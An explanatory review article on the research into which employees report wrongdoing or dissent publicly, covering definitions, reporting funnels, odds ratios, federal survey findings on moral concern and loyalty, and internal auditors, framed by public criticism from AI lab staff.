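# Which employees blow the whistle or dissent in public, and what this means for AI labs

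## What counts as speaking out, and how researchers study who does it

Whistleblowing is the disclosure of wrongdoing in an organization by a current or former member to someone who may be able to act on it. It is one of many ways employees object to what their employer does, from a remark in a meeting to a signed article in a newspaper. Most employees who see wrongdoing never report it. Fischer, Thielmann and Gollwitzer (2024), in *The role of personality in whistleblowing*, cite a survey at a military base in which 26% of those who had observed wrongdoing reported it, and another in the Australian public sector in which 39% did. Those figures include reports made only within the organization, so the share who went public must be smaller.

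For some forty years, psychologists, management scholars and economists have studied how people who speak out differ from those who keep quiet, comparing their jobs, rank, moral views, and what they could live on if they were out of work. The question now matters to AI labs, the companies that build the most capable AI models, because a number of their current and former employees criticized them in public between 2024 and 2026. Observers often say that most of these critics came from safety and policy teams, and few from the engineers who build products and infrastructure. Interpreting such a pattern requires a definition of speaking out and a way to count the people who could have spoken but didn't.

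### Whistleblowing, voice and public dissent

Most researchers use the definition that the management scholars Near and Miceli gave in *Organizational Dissidence* (1985). It describes whistleblowing as the disclosure, by former or current members of an organization, of "illegal, immoral or illegitimate practices" under their employer's control, to people or bodies that might do something about them. The whistleblower lacks the authority to stop the practice herself. Whistleblowing is internal if the recipient is inside the organization, such as a manager or an inspector, and external if the recipient is outside it, such as a regulator, a legislator or a journalist. The definition excludes suggestions for improving a legitimate practice that an employee dislikes.

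Those suggestions count as employee voice, a broader term for raising ideas, problems or objections at work to change something, whether or not anyone has done wrong. Public dissent is criticism of the employer addressed to the public, by name or anonymously. It doesn't have to involve lawbreaking either.

When a mechanic at a bus company finds that brake pads wear out faster than the inspection schedule assumes, and proposes at a staff meeting to check them more often, she is exercising employee voice. If she later discovers that a supervisor has been signing off brake inspections that nobody carried out, and tells the company's safety manager, she becomes an internal whistleblower. If the manager does nothing and she writes to the transport regulator, she becomes an external one. If she then gives the local paper an interview under her own name, and accuses the company of putting its timetable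 ahead of brake maintenance, she is dissenting in public. The categories can overlap, since the interview would also be external whistleblowing if it revealed the false signatures, but not if it only criticized the timetable.

Some scholars define whistleblowing more narrowly. Peter Jubb's 1999 definition, which Fischer and colleagues adopt, includes only disclosures that go to an outside body, enter the public record and are not part of the discloser's duties. Fischer and Gollwitzer (2023) note in *Whistleblowing Paradigms* that others exclude anonymous reports. The definition affects whom a study counts as a whistleblower. Near and Miceli expressly include people whose role requires them to report, so they would count an internal auditor who reports a fraud to the board, whereas Jubb would exclude her because reporting is part of her job.

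In his 1970 book *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, the economist Albert Hirschman wrote that an unhappy member of an organization can leave it (exit) or try to change it (voice). Loyalty favors voice, because someone attached to the organization will put off leaving and try complaining first. Near and Miceli class whistleblowing as voice. They also doubt that loyalty keeps people quiet. In case studies that Alan Westin published in 1981, most corporate whistleblowers considered themselves very loyal, complained inside first, and went outside only after they were rebuffed and punished. People can also combine exit and voice by resigning and then reporting. *Predictors of responses to organizational wrongdoing* (2008), a study of management accountants, found that the more retaliation the accountants expected, the more they intended to leave and the less they intended to stay and report. Those who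 believed more strongly that reporting problems was part of their job (role responsibility) had a stronger intention to report, whether they meant to stay or leave.

### The steps between an event and a public speaker

Several things have to happen before an event inside a company produces a name in a newspaper. An employee has to see the event, or get direct evidence of it, and judge it wrong. She then has to act, by telling somebody who could do something about it. She has to take the matter outside. And somebody outside has to listen. The chance that a given employee becomes a public speaker is the product of the chances at each step:

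$$P(\text{speaker}) = P(\text{sees}) \times P(\text{judges wrong} \mid \text{sees}) \times P(\text{acts} \mid \text{judges wrong}) \times P(\text{goes outside} \mid \text{acts}) \times P(\text{is heard} \mid \text{goes outside})$$

The vertical bar means "given that", and each condition includes all the earlier ones. The product shrinks quickly. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 20% of staff see something, 70% of those judge it wrong, 40% of those act, 10% of those go outside the company and 25% of those get a hearing. The result is 0.0014, or between one and two people in a staff of a thousand.

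Near and Miceli thought that every case passed through its stages in a fixed order, but later researchers dropped that assumption. Fischer and colleagues describe four phases of the decision (detecting and interpreting the wrongdoing, assuming personal responsibility, choosing a response, and weighing drawbacks against benefits), which can happen at the same time or lead back to earlier ones. For example, someone who cannot think of any way to correct the problem may decide that it was never her responsibility. The multiplication still works, because it only requires that all the conditions hold in the end, whatever order they were met in. But the steps can't be treated as independent, since an employee who fears the consequences of acting may deliberately avoid looking for wrongdoing.

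A single characteristic can also push two steps in opposite directions. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that senior staff are twice as likely as junior staff to see wrongdoing but half as likely to take what they see outside. A researcher who compared only how often each group speaks publicly would find no difference, because the two effects cancel, and would miss both. Rank could plausibly work this way in practice, since managers see more and get a better hearing inside the organization, so they have less reason to go elsewhere. The last factor, being heard, depends on journalists and audiences as much as on the employee.

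### Comparing speakers with the right people

In this literature, an observer is an employee who has personally seen wrongdoing or has direct evidence of it, and an inactive observer is one who did not report it. Studies that aim to explain the decision to report should compare whistleblowers with inactive observers, because other employees had no such decision to make. The figures in this table are invented.

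| Invented company of 1,000 | Finance staff | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Employees | 200 | 800 |
| Observers | 100 | 80 |
| Reported | 40 | 20 |
| Inactive observers | 60 | 60 |

In the finance department, 20% of all staff blew the whistle, compared with 2.5% of staff elsewhere, so finance staff look eight times as ready to speak out. Among employees who saw wrongdoing, the figures are 40% and 25%, so finance staff are 1.6 times as ready to report it. Most of the eightfold difference arises because they are five times as likely to see it.

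Researchers usually express such a comparison as an odds ratio. The odds of reporting are the number of people who reported divided by the number who did not. Among observers in finance, the odds are 40/60, or 0.67, and among the other observers they are 20/60, or 0.33. The odds ratio is therefore 2, where 1 would mean no association. If the calculation instead includes all staff, counting those who saw nothing as not reporting, the odds ratio is nearly 10.

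The representation ratio is a cruder measure that divides a group's share of the speakers by its share of the staff. A ratio above 1 means the group is over-represented. Finance employees are 40 of the 60 whistleblowers (67%) and 20% of the staff, so their ratio is 3.3. Because the ratio requires only a list of speakers and a rough headcount, it is often the only measure researchers can calculate from signatures on an open letter. But it combines every step of the process into one number, so a ratio of 3.3 could mean that finance people are brave, that they are well placed to notice fraud, or that reporters prefer to quote them.

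Researchers need surveys to find inactive observers. They usually model these on a questionnaire that the US Merit Systems Protection Board, which protects the federal civil service, has used in various versions since the 1980s. Bjørkelo and Bye's *On the Appropriatness of Research Design* describes how it works. Respondents go through a list of 18 kinds of wrongdoing and mark any they have personally observed or had direct evidence of in the past 12 months. They then pick the most serious one and state whether they reported it and to whom. Another method gives people a definition of whistleblowing and asks whether it fits them, but the answers can't distinguish inactive observers from people who saw no wrongdoing.

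Miceli and Near (1985), in *Characteristics of Organizational Climate and Perceived Wrongdoing Associated with Whistle-Blowing Decisions*, compared employees who reported wrongdoing with inactive observers. They surveyed nearly 8,600 employees of 15 organizations and found, unsurprisingly, that observers were more likely to report when they had convincing evidence and when the wrongdoing was serious. This comparison also has a weakness, because people decide for themselves whether what they saw was wrongdoing. A person with strict moral views may therefore count as an observer when a more relaxed colleague who saw the same thing does not.

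### What predicts intention, and what predicts action

Surveys of real whistleblowers are slow and awkward to run, so many researchers ask people what they would do instead. *Snitches Get Stitches and End Up in Ditches* (Nicholls, Fairs and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 217 studies of the intention to report. In 53.9% of them, participants responded to a hypothetical scenario, and in only 13.8%, researchers asked about past events. The findings on personal characteristics are inconsistent. Of twelve studies that examined gender, five found women more willing to report and seven found men more willing.

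Mesmer-Magnus and Viswesvaran (2005), in *Whistleblowing in Organizations*, tried to separate the intention to blow the whistle from the act by using a meta-analysis, which statistically pools earlier results. It covered 193 correlations from 26 samples, with 18,781 people in all. Characteristics of the person, the setting and the wrongdoing correlated more strongly with whether people said they would blow the whistle than with whether they had.

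The predictors of intention and of actual reporting also differ. People stated a stronger intention to report if they were older or held a higher-level job, and a weaker one if they faced a threat of retaliation. For actual reporting, the threat of retaliation made no visible difference, and the pooled studies had no data on age. Job level still predicted reporting, according to Bjørkelo and Bye. Fischer and Gollwitzer list the other characteristics whose correlation with actual reporting was at least 0.10, which is a low threshold. Reporting was more common among women, employees with longer tenure, good performers and people satisfied with their jobs. It was also more common where the wrongdoing was serious, where the organization's climate favored reporting and, surprisingly, where employees felt little support from their supervisors. Each of these correlations is based on two to six studies.

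Links with action are generally weaker than links with intention, but the size of the gap varies by predictor, and at least one predictor shows the reverse. Job satisfaction had a correlation of −0.01 with intention and 0.19 with action. Even 0.19 is small, accounting for under 4% of the variation in who reported.

Bjørkelo and Bye argue that part of the contrast comes from when researchers measure the predictor. Scenario studies measure it before the decision, while field surveys measure it afterwards, sometimes long afterwards, when reporting has already changed the person's working life. A whistleblower whose complaint succeeded may be more satisfied with her job because of that success. The clearest example is the perceived risk of retaliation. In a 1984 study by Miceli and Near, external whistleblowers rated their risk highest, followed by inactive observers, then internal whistleblowers,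 then people who had seen nothing. The external whistleblowers may have rated it highest because they had learned what happens to people who go outside, which is at least as likely an explanation as that fear does not deter. The same doubt applies to the finding about unsupportive supervisors. Characteristics that reporting cannot alter, such as gender or education, don't have this problem. For the rest, researchers would need to measure employees first and then see who reports. Neither Bjørkelo and Bye nor, nine years later, Fischer and Gollwitzer knew of any field study that had done so.

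### What people say they would do

Only two studies in the meta-analysis measured intention and action in the same people. The average correlation between intention and action was 0.05, close to zero. In one study, researchers asked fast-food restaurant employees whether they would report a co-worker who took or gave away an order of French fries, and whether they had reported such a theft in the past year. The correlation was 0.18. The reporting came before the question about intention, so some employees may have reported once, regretted it and decided never to do it again. Two studies like these cannot show that intentions are useless for predicting action, and Bjørkelo and Bye do not think they are.

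A laboratory experiment shows the gap more clearly. In 2012 the psychologists Bocchiaro, Zimbardo and Van Lange had an experimenter make an unethical request of 149 students at a Dutch university. He described a sensory deprivation study that had harmed earlier participants, and asked each student to write an enthusiastic message recruiting others for a new round. Students could report him to an ethics committee using a form in the laboratory. About 77% wrote the message, 14% refused, and 9.4% (14 people) reported him. When the researchers described the same situation to another 138 people, 64.5% predicted that they would report him and fewer than 4% that they would write the message.

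Bocchiaro and Zimbardo (2017), in *On the dynamics of disobedience*, ran a version with 600 students in Palermo, in six groups of 100, and recorded only refusals. In the group that read a description, 86% said they would refuse, but 21% refused in the group that met the experimenter alone. The refusal rate rose to 76% when two confederates of the researchers refused in the same room, but only to 26% when students heard that an earlier student had refused.

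These results also show how easy it is to misread odds ratios. The odds ratio for the presence of the two rebels was 12.6, but the share who refused rose less than fourfold, from 21% to 76%. For right-wing authoritarianism, a scale of deference to authority and convention, the odds ratio was 0.96 for each additional point, and the students' scores ran from 0 to 48. For a score 20 points higher, the odds ratio is about 0.45, which means the odds of refusing are less than half as high.

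The Dutch experiment found no personality trait that set the whistleblowers apart, but there were only 14 of them, so it could easily have missed one. Fischer and colleagues calculate that its correlations with emotionality and openness to experience were of medium size. Bocchiaro and Zimbardo say that simply asking "What would you do?" may have made people suspect something was wrong. The people who predicted what they would do were also not the people who were tested, so neither experiment compared anyone's prediction with their own behavior. Still, most students complied even though they had no salary or career at stake with this experimenter, so fear of losing a job cannot be the whole reason people report less than they expect to.

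Oelrich (2021), in *Intention without action?*, compared stated intention with actual behavior among 1,416 employees of private companies in China, Germany and Russia. Nearly a fifth had suspected a serious economic crime, such as fraud or corruption, at their current company, and they answered questions about what they had done. The others answered matching questions about an imagined case. Stated intention averaged 3.35 on a scale from 1 to 5. Actual behavior, scored as 5 for reporting and 1 for silence, averaged 2.70, which means that a little over 42% of those who had suspected a crime reported it.

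The gap in level remained, though it was far narrower than in the laboratory. The predictors matched better than the meta-analysis would suggest. In both groups, fear of retaliation was associated with less reporting, and compliance measures, such as a code of conduct or a compliance officer, were associated with more. But in the main analysis, the coefficient for fear was four times as large in the real case (−0.32) as in the imagined one (−0.08). Oelrich concludes that studies of intention can identify the right factors but get the size of their effects wrong. The evidence for a difference in size is weaker for compliance measures, whose effect was larger in real cases under one statistical method but not under another.

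Contrary to the meta-analysis, tenure, rank and gender had no detectable effect on either intention or action. This is limited evidence against an effect, because the analysis of real cases covered only 215 people and its margin of error for rank is wide enough to include a moderate effect. The timing problem also applies here, because employees recalled their fears after they had reported or kept silent, and those who kept silent had a reason to remember being afraid.

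On this reading, Oelrich's respondents underestimated how much their circumstances influenced them. Chicago Booth's *Whistle-Blowers Act out of a Sense of Morality* reports the opposite error in a study by the psychologists Dungan, Young and Waytz, who also analyzed a large survey of federal employees. They found that 150 people from many professions expected organizational factors to affect whistleblowing much more than they appeared to. These people were also poor at predicting how much loyalty and concern for others mattered.

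## Federal employees: moral concern and loyalty

In *The power of moral concerns in predicting whistleblowing decisions* (2019), the psychologists Dungan, Young and Waytz used the 2010 Merit Principles Survey to test whether moral concerns still predict reporting after allowing for fear, evidence, management and working conditions. The Merit Systems Protection Board sent the survey to civil servants across the US government. It covers both real and hypothetical reports, and identifies employees who saw wrongdoing but did not report it.

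### How many reported, and to whom

The Board invited 71,970 full-time employees from 24 departments and agencies to take part, and 42,020 (58%) replied. Of the 38,233 respondents Dungan and colleagues could classify, 3,770 said that in the past year they had personally observed or obtained direct evidence of illegal or wasteful activity involving their agency. The other 34,463 said they had not.

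Of the observers, 1,312 did not report what they saw. Another 1,764 told someone who could act on it, and the researchers counted them as whistleblowers. The researchers excluded 601 who had told only friends, relatives, co-workers or an unspecified "other", and 93 who didn't answer the question.

| Step | Employees | Share of previous step | Share of all classified staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classified | 38,233 | – | 100% |
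| Observed wrongdoing | 3,770 | 9.9% | 9.9% |
| Reported it to someone who could act | 1,764 | 46.8% | 4.6% |
| Reported it outside | 359 | 20.4% | 0.94% |
| Told the news media | about 22 | about 6% | about 0.06% |

Nine in ten employees saw nothing to report. Nearly half of those who did see something reported it, but four-fifths of these whistleblowers (1,405 people) went no further than a supervisor, a senior official or the agency's own inspector general. Of the 359 who reported outside the agency, 272 had also reported inside it, and the other 87 used only outside channels.

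"Outside" is also a broad category here. It includes union representatives, law enforcement and federal watchdogs such as the Government Accountability Office, as well as members of Congress, advocacy groups and journalists. *Blowing The Whistle* (2011), a Merit Systems Protection Board report on the same survey, gives the breakdown. Of the observers, 7.2% told a union representative, by far the most common outside recipient, while only 1.8% told a member of Congress or congressional staff and 0.6% told the news media. The 22 people in the table are calculated from that last figure, and the number is approximate because the Board weighted its percentages to represent the whole workforce. In 1992 the share who told the media was 0.2%, but with so few people involved, the increase may be due to chance. Employees trusted the media to keep their identity secret less than they trusted any of the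 official bodies on the Board's list.

The survey covered only current government employees. When some respondents said they had been fired in reprisal, the Board noted that they could be in the sample only if they had been reinstated or rehired. The counts therefore leave out anyone who resigned in protest, or lost their job after talking to a reporter, and did not return. The true share of employees who went public is probably higher than 0.06%, but the survey cannot show by how much.

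The wrongdoing was mostly bureaucratic. For 60% of observers, the most serious problem was waste, such as a badly managed program or needless purchases. Only 4% named a danger to public health or safety. However, 35% of cases involved more than $100,000.

### Fourteen factors in one model

From the survey's 325 variables, Dungan and colleagues picked 147 that might predict whistleblowing, then dropped 35 that too many people had left blank. They ran a factor analysis on the rest, which groups questions that people tend to answer in similar ways, so that one score can stand for several questions. For this they used the answers of the non-observers, which couldn't be used to study the decision to report. They settled on 14 factors and checked that the same grouping fitted the observers' answers acceptably well. Each observer's score on a factor is the average of their answers to its questions.

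The two factors of most interest are concern for others and loyalty. Five questions measure concern for others, including one on whether making a difference in society means more to the employee than personal achievement. Another five measure loyalty, covering whether worries such as harming the agency's reputation, getting someone in trouble or appearing disloyal would affect a decision to report.

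The researchers entered all 14 scores into a logistic regression, which has this form:

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = b_0 + b_1x_1 + b_2x_2 + \dots + b_{14}x_{14}$$

Here $p$ is the chance that an observer reported, and each $x$ is the observer's score on one factor. Each $b$ is the change in the log odds of reporting when that score rises by one point and the other 13 stay the same. The odds ratio is $e^b$. For concern for others, $b$ is 0.280, so the odds ratio is $e^{0.280}$, or 1.32. The table below shows the main results for actual reporting, and its last column gives the range of values reasonably compatible with the data.

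| Factor | What the questions cover | Odds ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concern for others | Commitment to public service and other people's rights | 1.32 | 1.20–1.45 |
| Understanding of agencies | Knowing what each watchdog does with reports | 1.16 | 1.06–1.26 |
| Organizational fairness | Fair treatment, hiring and promotion | 1.13 | 1.03–1.23 |
| Fear of reprisal | Worry about promotion, appraisals and favors | 1.00 | 0.90–1.11 |
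| Loyalty | Worry about harming colleagues or the agency | 0.88 | 0.76–1.00 |
| Importance of protections | Wanting anonymity and safety from reprisal | 0.85 | 0.74–0.95 |
| Doubts about the act | Worry about weak proof or a trivial offense | 0.83 | 0.75–0.92 |

Concern for others has the largest odds ratio of the 14 factors, but its effect is moderate. Excluding the 601 people who told only friends or co-workers, 57% of observers reported. If an observer with a 57% chance of reporting scored one point higher on concern for others (on a scale from 1 to 5), her chance would rise to 64%. One more point on loyalty (on a scale from 1 to 4) would instead lower it from 57% to 54%.

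Loyalty is a weaker predictor than the study's emphasis on moral concerns suggests. The importance of protections and doubts about the act both had larger effects. When the researchers also accounted for how often the wrongdoing happened and how much it cost, concern for others remained significant but loyalty became only marginally significant. However, loyalty had the strongest effect of any factor on what the same observers said they would do in an imagined case. This may be partly because the loyalty questions also begin by asking the employee to imagine discovering wrongdoing tomorrow.

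The odds ratio of 1.00 for fear of reprisal describes only the association that remains after the model holds constant how important employees consider protections. Employees who fear reprisal presumably also want protection from it, and those who put more weight on protection reported less, so the figure does not show that frightened employees reported as often as calm ones. In imagined cases, fear did lower the stated likelihood of reporting. Oelrich found the opposite pattern among private-sector employees, with fear mattering more in real cases than in imagined ones.

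Dungan and colleagues also added years employed, education and supervisory status. Together these did not significantly improve the model (p = 0.071; the conventional threshold is 0.05), and both moral factors remained significant. This tests whether the three characteristics add anything beyond the 14 factors already in the model. Supervisors might still report more often than their staff because they understand the watchdogs better, for example, but that difference would appear in the model as an effect of understanding. The added characteristics did not include occupation, so the analysis can't show whether accountants report more than engineers.

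### Inside or outside

A second regression compared whistleblowers who kept their reports inside the organization with those who took them outside. Moral concern made no detectable difference. Whistleblowers who thought their organization was fair were more likely to keep their reports inside (odds ratio 1.17 per point), as were those whose agency had taught them about whistleblowing (1.12).

This result does not support the view of some scholars that external whistleblowing is antisocial. If anything, people with more concern for others were more likely to report externally. But the odds ratio for keeping a report internal was 0.88, with an interval from 0.69 to 1.07, so the data are compatible with either no effect or a fair-sized one. It would also be a mistake to apply the finding to people who speak to the press, because most of the "external" group probably went to a union representative,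 and the couple of dozen people who told journalists are too few to affect the result.

The causation behind the fairness finding could plausibly run in reverse. Three-quarters of the external whistleblowers had also reported internally. If their managers ignored or punished them, they would have had good reason to call the organization unfair by the time they took the survey. Unfair treatment may also push people to report externally, but the survey can't separate the two explanations.

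### Answers given after the act

The same problem affects the main result. Employees described their values up to a year after they had reported or kept silent, in a survey that they knew was about whistleblowing and other prohibited practices. By then, those who had reported a boss had a reason to think of themselves as people who put the public first, and those who had kept quiet had a reason to say that loyalty matters. The survey measured concern for others partly by whether employees agreed that they were "not afraid to go to bat for the rights of others", even at the risk of ridicule. A whistleblower who agreed may have been describing her decision to report.

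Employees' fear could also have risen or fallen. According to the Merit Systems Protection Board, 44% of employees identified as the source of a report said nothing happened to them, while 22% said they suffered an actual reprisal. The first group may have become less afraid and the second more afraid, and these changes could cancel out.

Dungan and colleagues tried to address this with a second study of 150 workers recruited online. The invitation mentioned only a workplace survey. Participants answered one question for each of the 14 factors, in random order, before learning that they would be asked how likely they were to report unethical behavior. Concern for others and loyalty again predicted their answers, and no other factor was a significant predictor.

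Participants stated their values before answering the question about reporting, so they could not have adjusted those values to fit their answer. But the question was about an imagined case, and people's intentions often differ widely from their actions. The study therefore doesn't show that moral concern comes before a real report. It also doesn't show that the other 12 factors are irrelevant, because a sample of 150 could easily miss small effects.

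The same workers underrated moral motives when they predicted what would lead someone at their organization to blow the whistle. They ranked protection from reprisal, fear of reprisal and organizational fairness highest of the 14 factors, with concern for others ninth and loyalty eleventh.

Federal employees answered rather differently when the Board asked what would encourage them to report. Some 97% said it would be important that the activity might endanger lives, 90% that something would be done about it, and only 16% that they could receive a cash award. The Board gives 62% for protection from reprisal, but this is probably an error. In its appendix, the answers to that question add up to only 77%, while those to the other questions add up to about 100%. Restoring the missing answers would give about 85%. The two surveys may differ because the federal employees were describing themselves,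 while the 150 workers were describing a colleague. People may attribute moral motives to themselves and career concerns to others.

### Fairness against loyalty

Experiments offer better evidence of cause because the researcher decides who thinks about which value. *The whistleblower's dilemma and the fairness–loyalty tradeoff* (Waytz, Dungan and Young, 2013) proposed that reporting someone forces a choice between two things most people value: fairness, which requires treating everyone by the same rules, and loyalty, which requires favoring one's own group.

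They first measured how strongly 83 people preferred fairness to loyalty, and asked them how likely they would be to report seven offenses, from taking a dollar out of a tip jar to a fatal stabbing, if the offender was a stranger, an acquaintance, a close friend or a close relative. People who preferred fairness more strongly tended to be more willing to report, with a correlation of 0.28. When the two values were scored separately, neither predicted willingness. This suggests that willingness to report depends on which value people put first when the two conflict.

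Next, they randomly assigned 142 people to write short essays on why it is more important to be just than loyal, or the reverse. Average willingness to report, on a scale from 1 to 7, was 4.98 after the fairness essays and 4.47 after the loyalty essays. Participants might have guessed the purpose and given the answers they thought the researchers wanted, so the researchers repeated the experiment with 151 people and presented the essays and the questions as separate studies. The difference was smaller this time (4.67 against 4.30). In both versions, the difference was clearest when the offender was a relative or friend and was not detectable when the offender was a stranger.

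Another 135 people recalled an occasion when they had reported someone they knew for doing wrong, or had chosen not to. Independent readers found that 72% of those who had reported gave fairness as a reason, compared with 5% of those who had not. Loyalty was a reason for 23% of those who had reported and 49% of those who had not. These accounts are open to the same doubt as the federal survey, because people were explaining a decision they had already made.

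In the last experiment, 157 online workers wrote an essay on the importance of either fairness or loyalty among fellow workers on their platform. They then saw a sloppy piece of work, supposedly by the previous participant, and rated whether to block that person from future studies and whether that person had broken the platform's rules. Their ratings averaged 4.36 out of 7 after the fairness essay and 3.72 after the loyalty essay.

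Waytz and colleagues call this real whistleblowing. The act at least had an apparent consequence for someone else, but the participants risked nothing, did not know the person and were accusing a fellow worker rather than an employer. Unlike the survey, the experiments show that thinking about fairness or loyalty can shift a person's answer a little, but they didn't test whether a similar shift would survive the prospect of losing a job. Waytz, Dungan and Young themselves wrote in the *New York Times* that a five-minute writing task would not make government contractors leak confidential information.

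The effect of loyalty may depend on what employees are loyal to. Someone loyal to the agency may report a colleague to save it from a scandal, while someone loyal to the colleague has a reason to protect them. Odri, Volarov and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Whistleblowing Intention*, surveyed 220 employees in Serbia and found that those more committed to their organization had a stronger intention to report wrongdoing internally. This need not contradict the federal result, because the two surveys measured different things. The Serbian survey measured attachment to the organization, with statements about belonging and about whether it would be right to leave. The loyalty questions in the federal survey measured worry about the damage a report might do, including to the employee's own relations with co-workers.

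van Houwelingen, Bobocel and Okimoto (2025) argue that employees also have to choose between loyalties, such as a narrow one to a team and a wider one to a more inclusive group. In their account, how abstractly a person thinks about the situation helps determine whether she reports. The trade-off between fairness and loyalty is probably most useful for explaining why people don't report those close to them. It is less useful for predicting who will criticize an employer, because critics of an employer often believe they are serving it.

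### Moral conviction

An employee can be concerned for others in general without objecting to anything in particular, whereas moral conviction is about a specific issue. The psychologist Linda Skitka and her colleagues define it as the belief that an attitude reflects one's core beliefs about right and wrong. *The Psychology of Moral Conviction* (Skitka, Hanson and colleagues, 2021) reports that people experience such attitudes as objectively true for everyone. It also reports that these attitudes differ from strong opinions that have no moral basis, and that authorities and peers have comparatively little influence on them.

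People differ in how far they see an issue as a matter of right and wrong. They differ widely even over abortion, and they differ over taxation too. Two civil servants could get the same survey score for concern for others and both dislike an expensive contract, but one might consider it poor management while the other considers it theft from the public. Only the second holds a moral conviction about the contract, and their scores would not show that difference.

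The difference could matter most after a manager has rejected an employee's concern. In an interview for Hidden Brain's *Moral Combat*, Skitka described research on how people reacted to a Supreme Court ruling. Many accepted the ruling even when they disagreed with it, but people with strong moral convictions did not. Their trust in the Court and their belief in its legitimacy rose if it ruled their way and fell if it didn't. An employee with a strong moral conviction might react similarly to an internal review, treating a rejection as evidence against the reviewers and a reason to report outside the organization. This extension of the research is plausible, but the federal survey can't test it because none of its 14 factors measured conviction about the wrongdoing the employee had seen.

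This distinction may also help explain why earlier research on morality and whistleblowing is inconsistent. Neither Mesmer-Magnus and Viswesvaran's meta-analysis nor a 2009 review by Vadera, Aguilera and Caza found a consistent link between moral values and reporting. Dungan and colleagues note that in studies with hypothetical scenarios, people who scored higher on tests of moral reasoning were more willing to report, while a field experiment on actual reporting found the reverse. They suggest that the results conflict because morality can pull people toward both fairness and loyalty. "Morality" in these studies may also cover several things with different effects, including skill at reasoning about dilemmas, commitment to public service and conviction about one issue.

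One large survey is good evidence that federal employees who reported wrongdoing expressed more concern for others than those who kept quiet, but it does not overturn the record above. The evidence that this concern led them to report is weaker and comes mainly from small experiments in which participants lost nothing by speaking up.

### Newer federal data

When Dungan and colleagues published in 2019, the 2010 survey was the latest in the series to include direct questions about whistleblowing. The proposed questions for the Merit Systems Protection Board's *2021 Merit Principles Survey* cover whether officials punished or threatened someone for disclosing wrongdoing, but not whether employees saw wrongdoing themselves and reported it, so the newer survey can't be used to repeat the analysis.

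The share of federal employees who said they had experienced retaliation for whistleblowing or seen it happen to others rose from 8.1% in 2010 to 14.3% in 2016, then fell to 6.5% in 2021, according to the Merit Systems Protection Board's *Perceptions of Prohibited Personnel Practices* (2023). These percentages depend partly on how many people reported anything, so a fall could mean that managers became more tolerant or that fewer employees spoke up.

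More recent figures suggest that employees are much less confident. The Partnership for Public Service, a nonprofit that studies the federal government, surveyed 11,083 employees in November and December 2025, and 22.5% believed they could safely report a suspected violation of a law or rule. The figure in the government's own 2024 survey was 71.9%, according to *Federal workforce unhappy, disengaged, new survey finds* (2026).

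The Partnership warns that its results are not directly comparable with the government's. It had no staff list to sample from, so it opened the survey to all federal employees, and unhappy ones may have been more likely to answer. Confidence could well have fallen after a year of deep staff cuts, but the size of the drop is uncertain. The figure also measures expected retribution, which did not predict well who had reported in the 2010 data.

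Better numbers may not come soon, because the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's human resources agency, canceled its annual Federal Employee Viewpoint Survey (FEVS) in August 2025. In November 2026 it formally replaced the survey with separate ones run by each agency (Wagner, 2026, *OPM formally ends FEVS in favor of agency-specific surveys*). The plan OPM proposed in July would set few rules on how much of their results agencies had to publish (Wagner, *OPM proposes 'decentralized' FEVS with fewer questions and less transparency*).

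## Internal auditors: when finding problems is the job

Dungan and colleagues left occupation out of their analysis of federal employees, so it can't show whether people who look for problems as part of their job are more willing to report them. Internal auditors, the clearest example of such people, check their employer's accounts and procedures and tell its managers or board what they find.

### What audit directors did

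*Who Blows the Whistle and Why?* (Miceli, Near and Schwenk, 1991) analyzed survey answers from 653 directors of internal auditing who believed they had observed wrongdoing by employees or managers in their organization. The directors were less likely to report it if they didn't feel compelled to, morally or by their role, if they rated their own job performance as below average, or if they worked for a highly bureaucratic organization.

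Even the head of an audit department might keep quiet about wrongdoing. Near and Miceli pointed out in 1985 that auditors and others in "overseer" roles can come under unofficial pressure to ignore what the rules require them to report. They mention a Defense Department auditor who reported a contractor's inflated prices for aircraft parts and said his employer then transferred him against his will. A formal duty to report is therefore different from role responsibility, which is an employee's own belief that reporting is part of the job and can differ between two auditors with the same contract.

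The directors were more likely to go to an outside agency if they thought the wrongdoing harmed the public or their co-workers, if there were few other observers, or if their organization was highly regulated. They were also more likely to go outside over theft by relatively low-level workers, which is surprising if external whistleblowing means defying powerful bosses. But a company may have little to lose from calling the police about a clerk who steals, so management may have fully supported some of these reports.

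Miceli and Near returned to role responsibility in 2002 with three sets of data: the Merit Systems Protection Board's 1980 survey of federal employees, 1,046 responses to a questionnaire from the Institute of Internal Auditors' research foundation, and answers from 1,952 women in the federal executive branch who had experienced sexual harassment. *Making Sense of Whistle-Blowing's Antecedents*, by Vadera, Aguilera and Caza, reports that observers were more likely to blow the whistle if they saw it as part of their role. Whistleblowers who saw it that way were also more likely to think their report had been effective. This suggests that a role can encourage reporting even without a feeling of obligation, because an auditor who expects managers to act on her findings has more reason to present them.

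The timing problem in the federal survey applies here too, since a director who knew about a fraud and didn't report it has an obvious reason to say doing so wasn't her job.

### Duty and conscience

Miceli and colleagues mention moral compulsion and role prescription together in their summary of the 1991 result, so the summary doesn't show whether directors who simply thought reporting was their job behaved differently from those who felt morally bound. Other research suggests that role responsibility is the more dependable predictor. Vadera and colleagues list it among the factors that studies have linked fairly consistently with whistleblowing, and personal morality among those with mixed results. For example, in Keenan's survey of managers, published in 2000, moral perceptions were positively related to the likelihood of reporting less serious fraud, but the relationship was negative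 among the 188 middle managers.

However, Vadera and colleagues use the term "role responsibility" broadly. Their evidence on it includes studies of Israeli soldiers and South Korean police officers that measured whether participants thought people who mattered to them would want them to report. An officer can expect his colleagues to approve of a report without believing he has a duty to make it.

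Conscience may matter more for where people report. Henik's 2008 dissertation, which Vadera and colleagues also review, combined a laboratory experiment with interviews about 60 episodes in which people had reported wrongdoing or stayed silent. Anger at the wrongdoing led people to report to management, while threats to their strongly held values led them to report outside the organization. This fits the earlier suggestion that people with a strong moral conviction are less willing to accept having their concerns rejected internally.

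It may also fit the audit directors, who were more likely to go outside the organization when they thought the public or their co-workers had suffered harm. An auditor's duty usually ends once she has told the manager or committee named in her job description, but if they do nothing, a moral objection to the fraud would remain. Henik didn't study auditors in particular, though, so it is only a guess that auditors who act from duty stop there while those who object morally go outside.

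### Access, duty and selection

Auditors could report more wrongdoing than other employees for three reasons. Their work gives them access to evidence, which makes them more likely to see wrongdoing. It also gives them a duty to report, which makes them more likely to act on what they see. Finally, the job may select for people who already care about rules and honest accounts, which can make auditors more likely to judge something wrong, act on it, and report it outside the organization.

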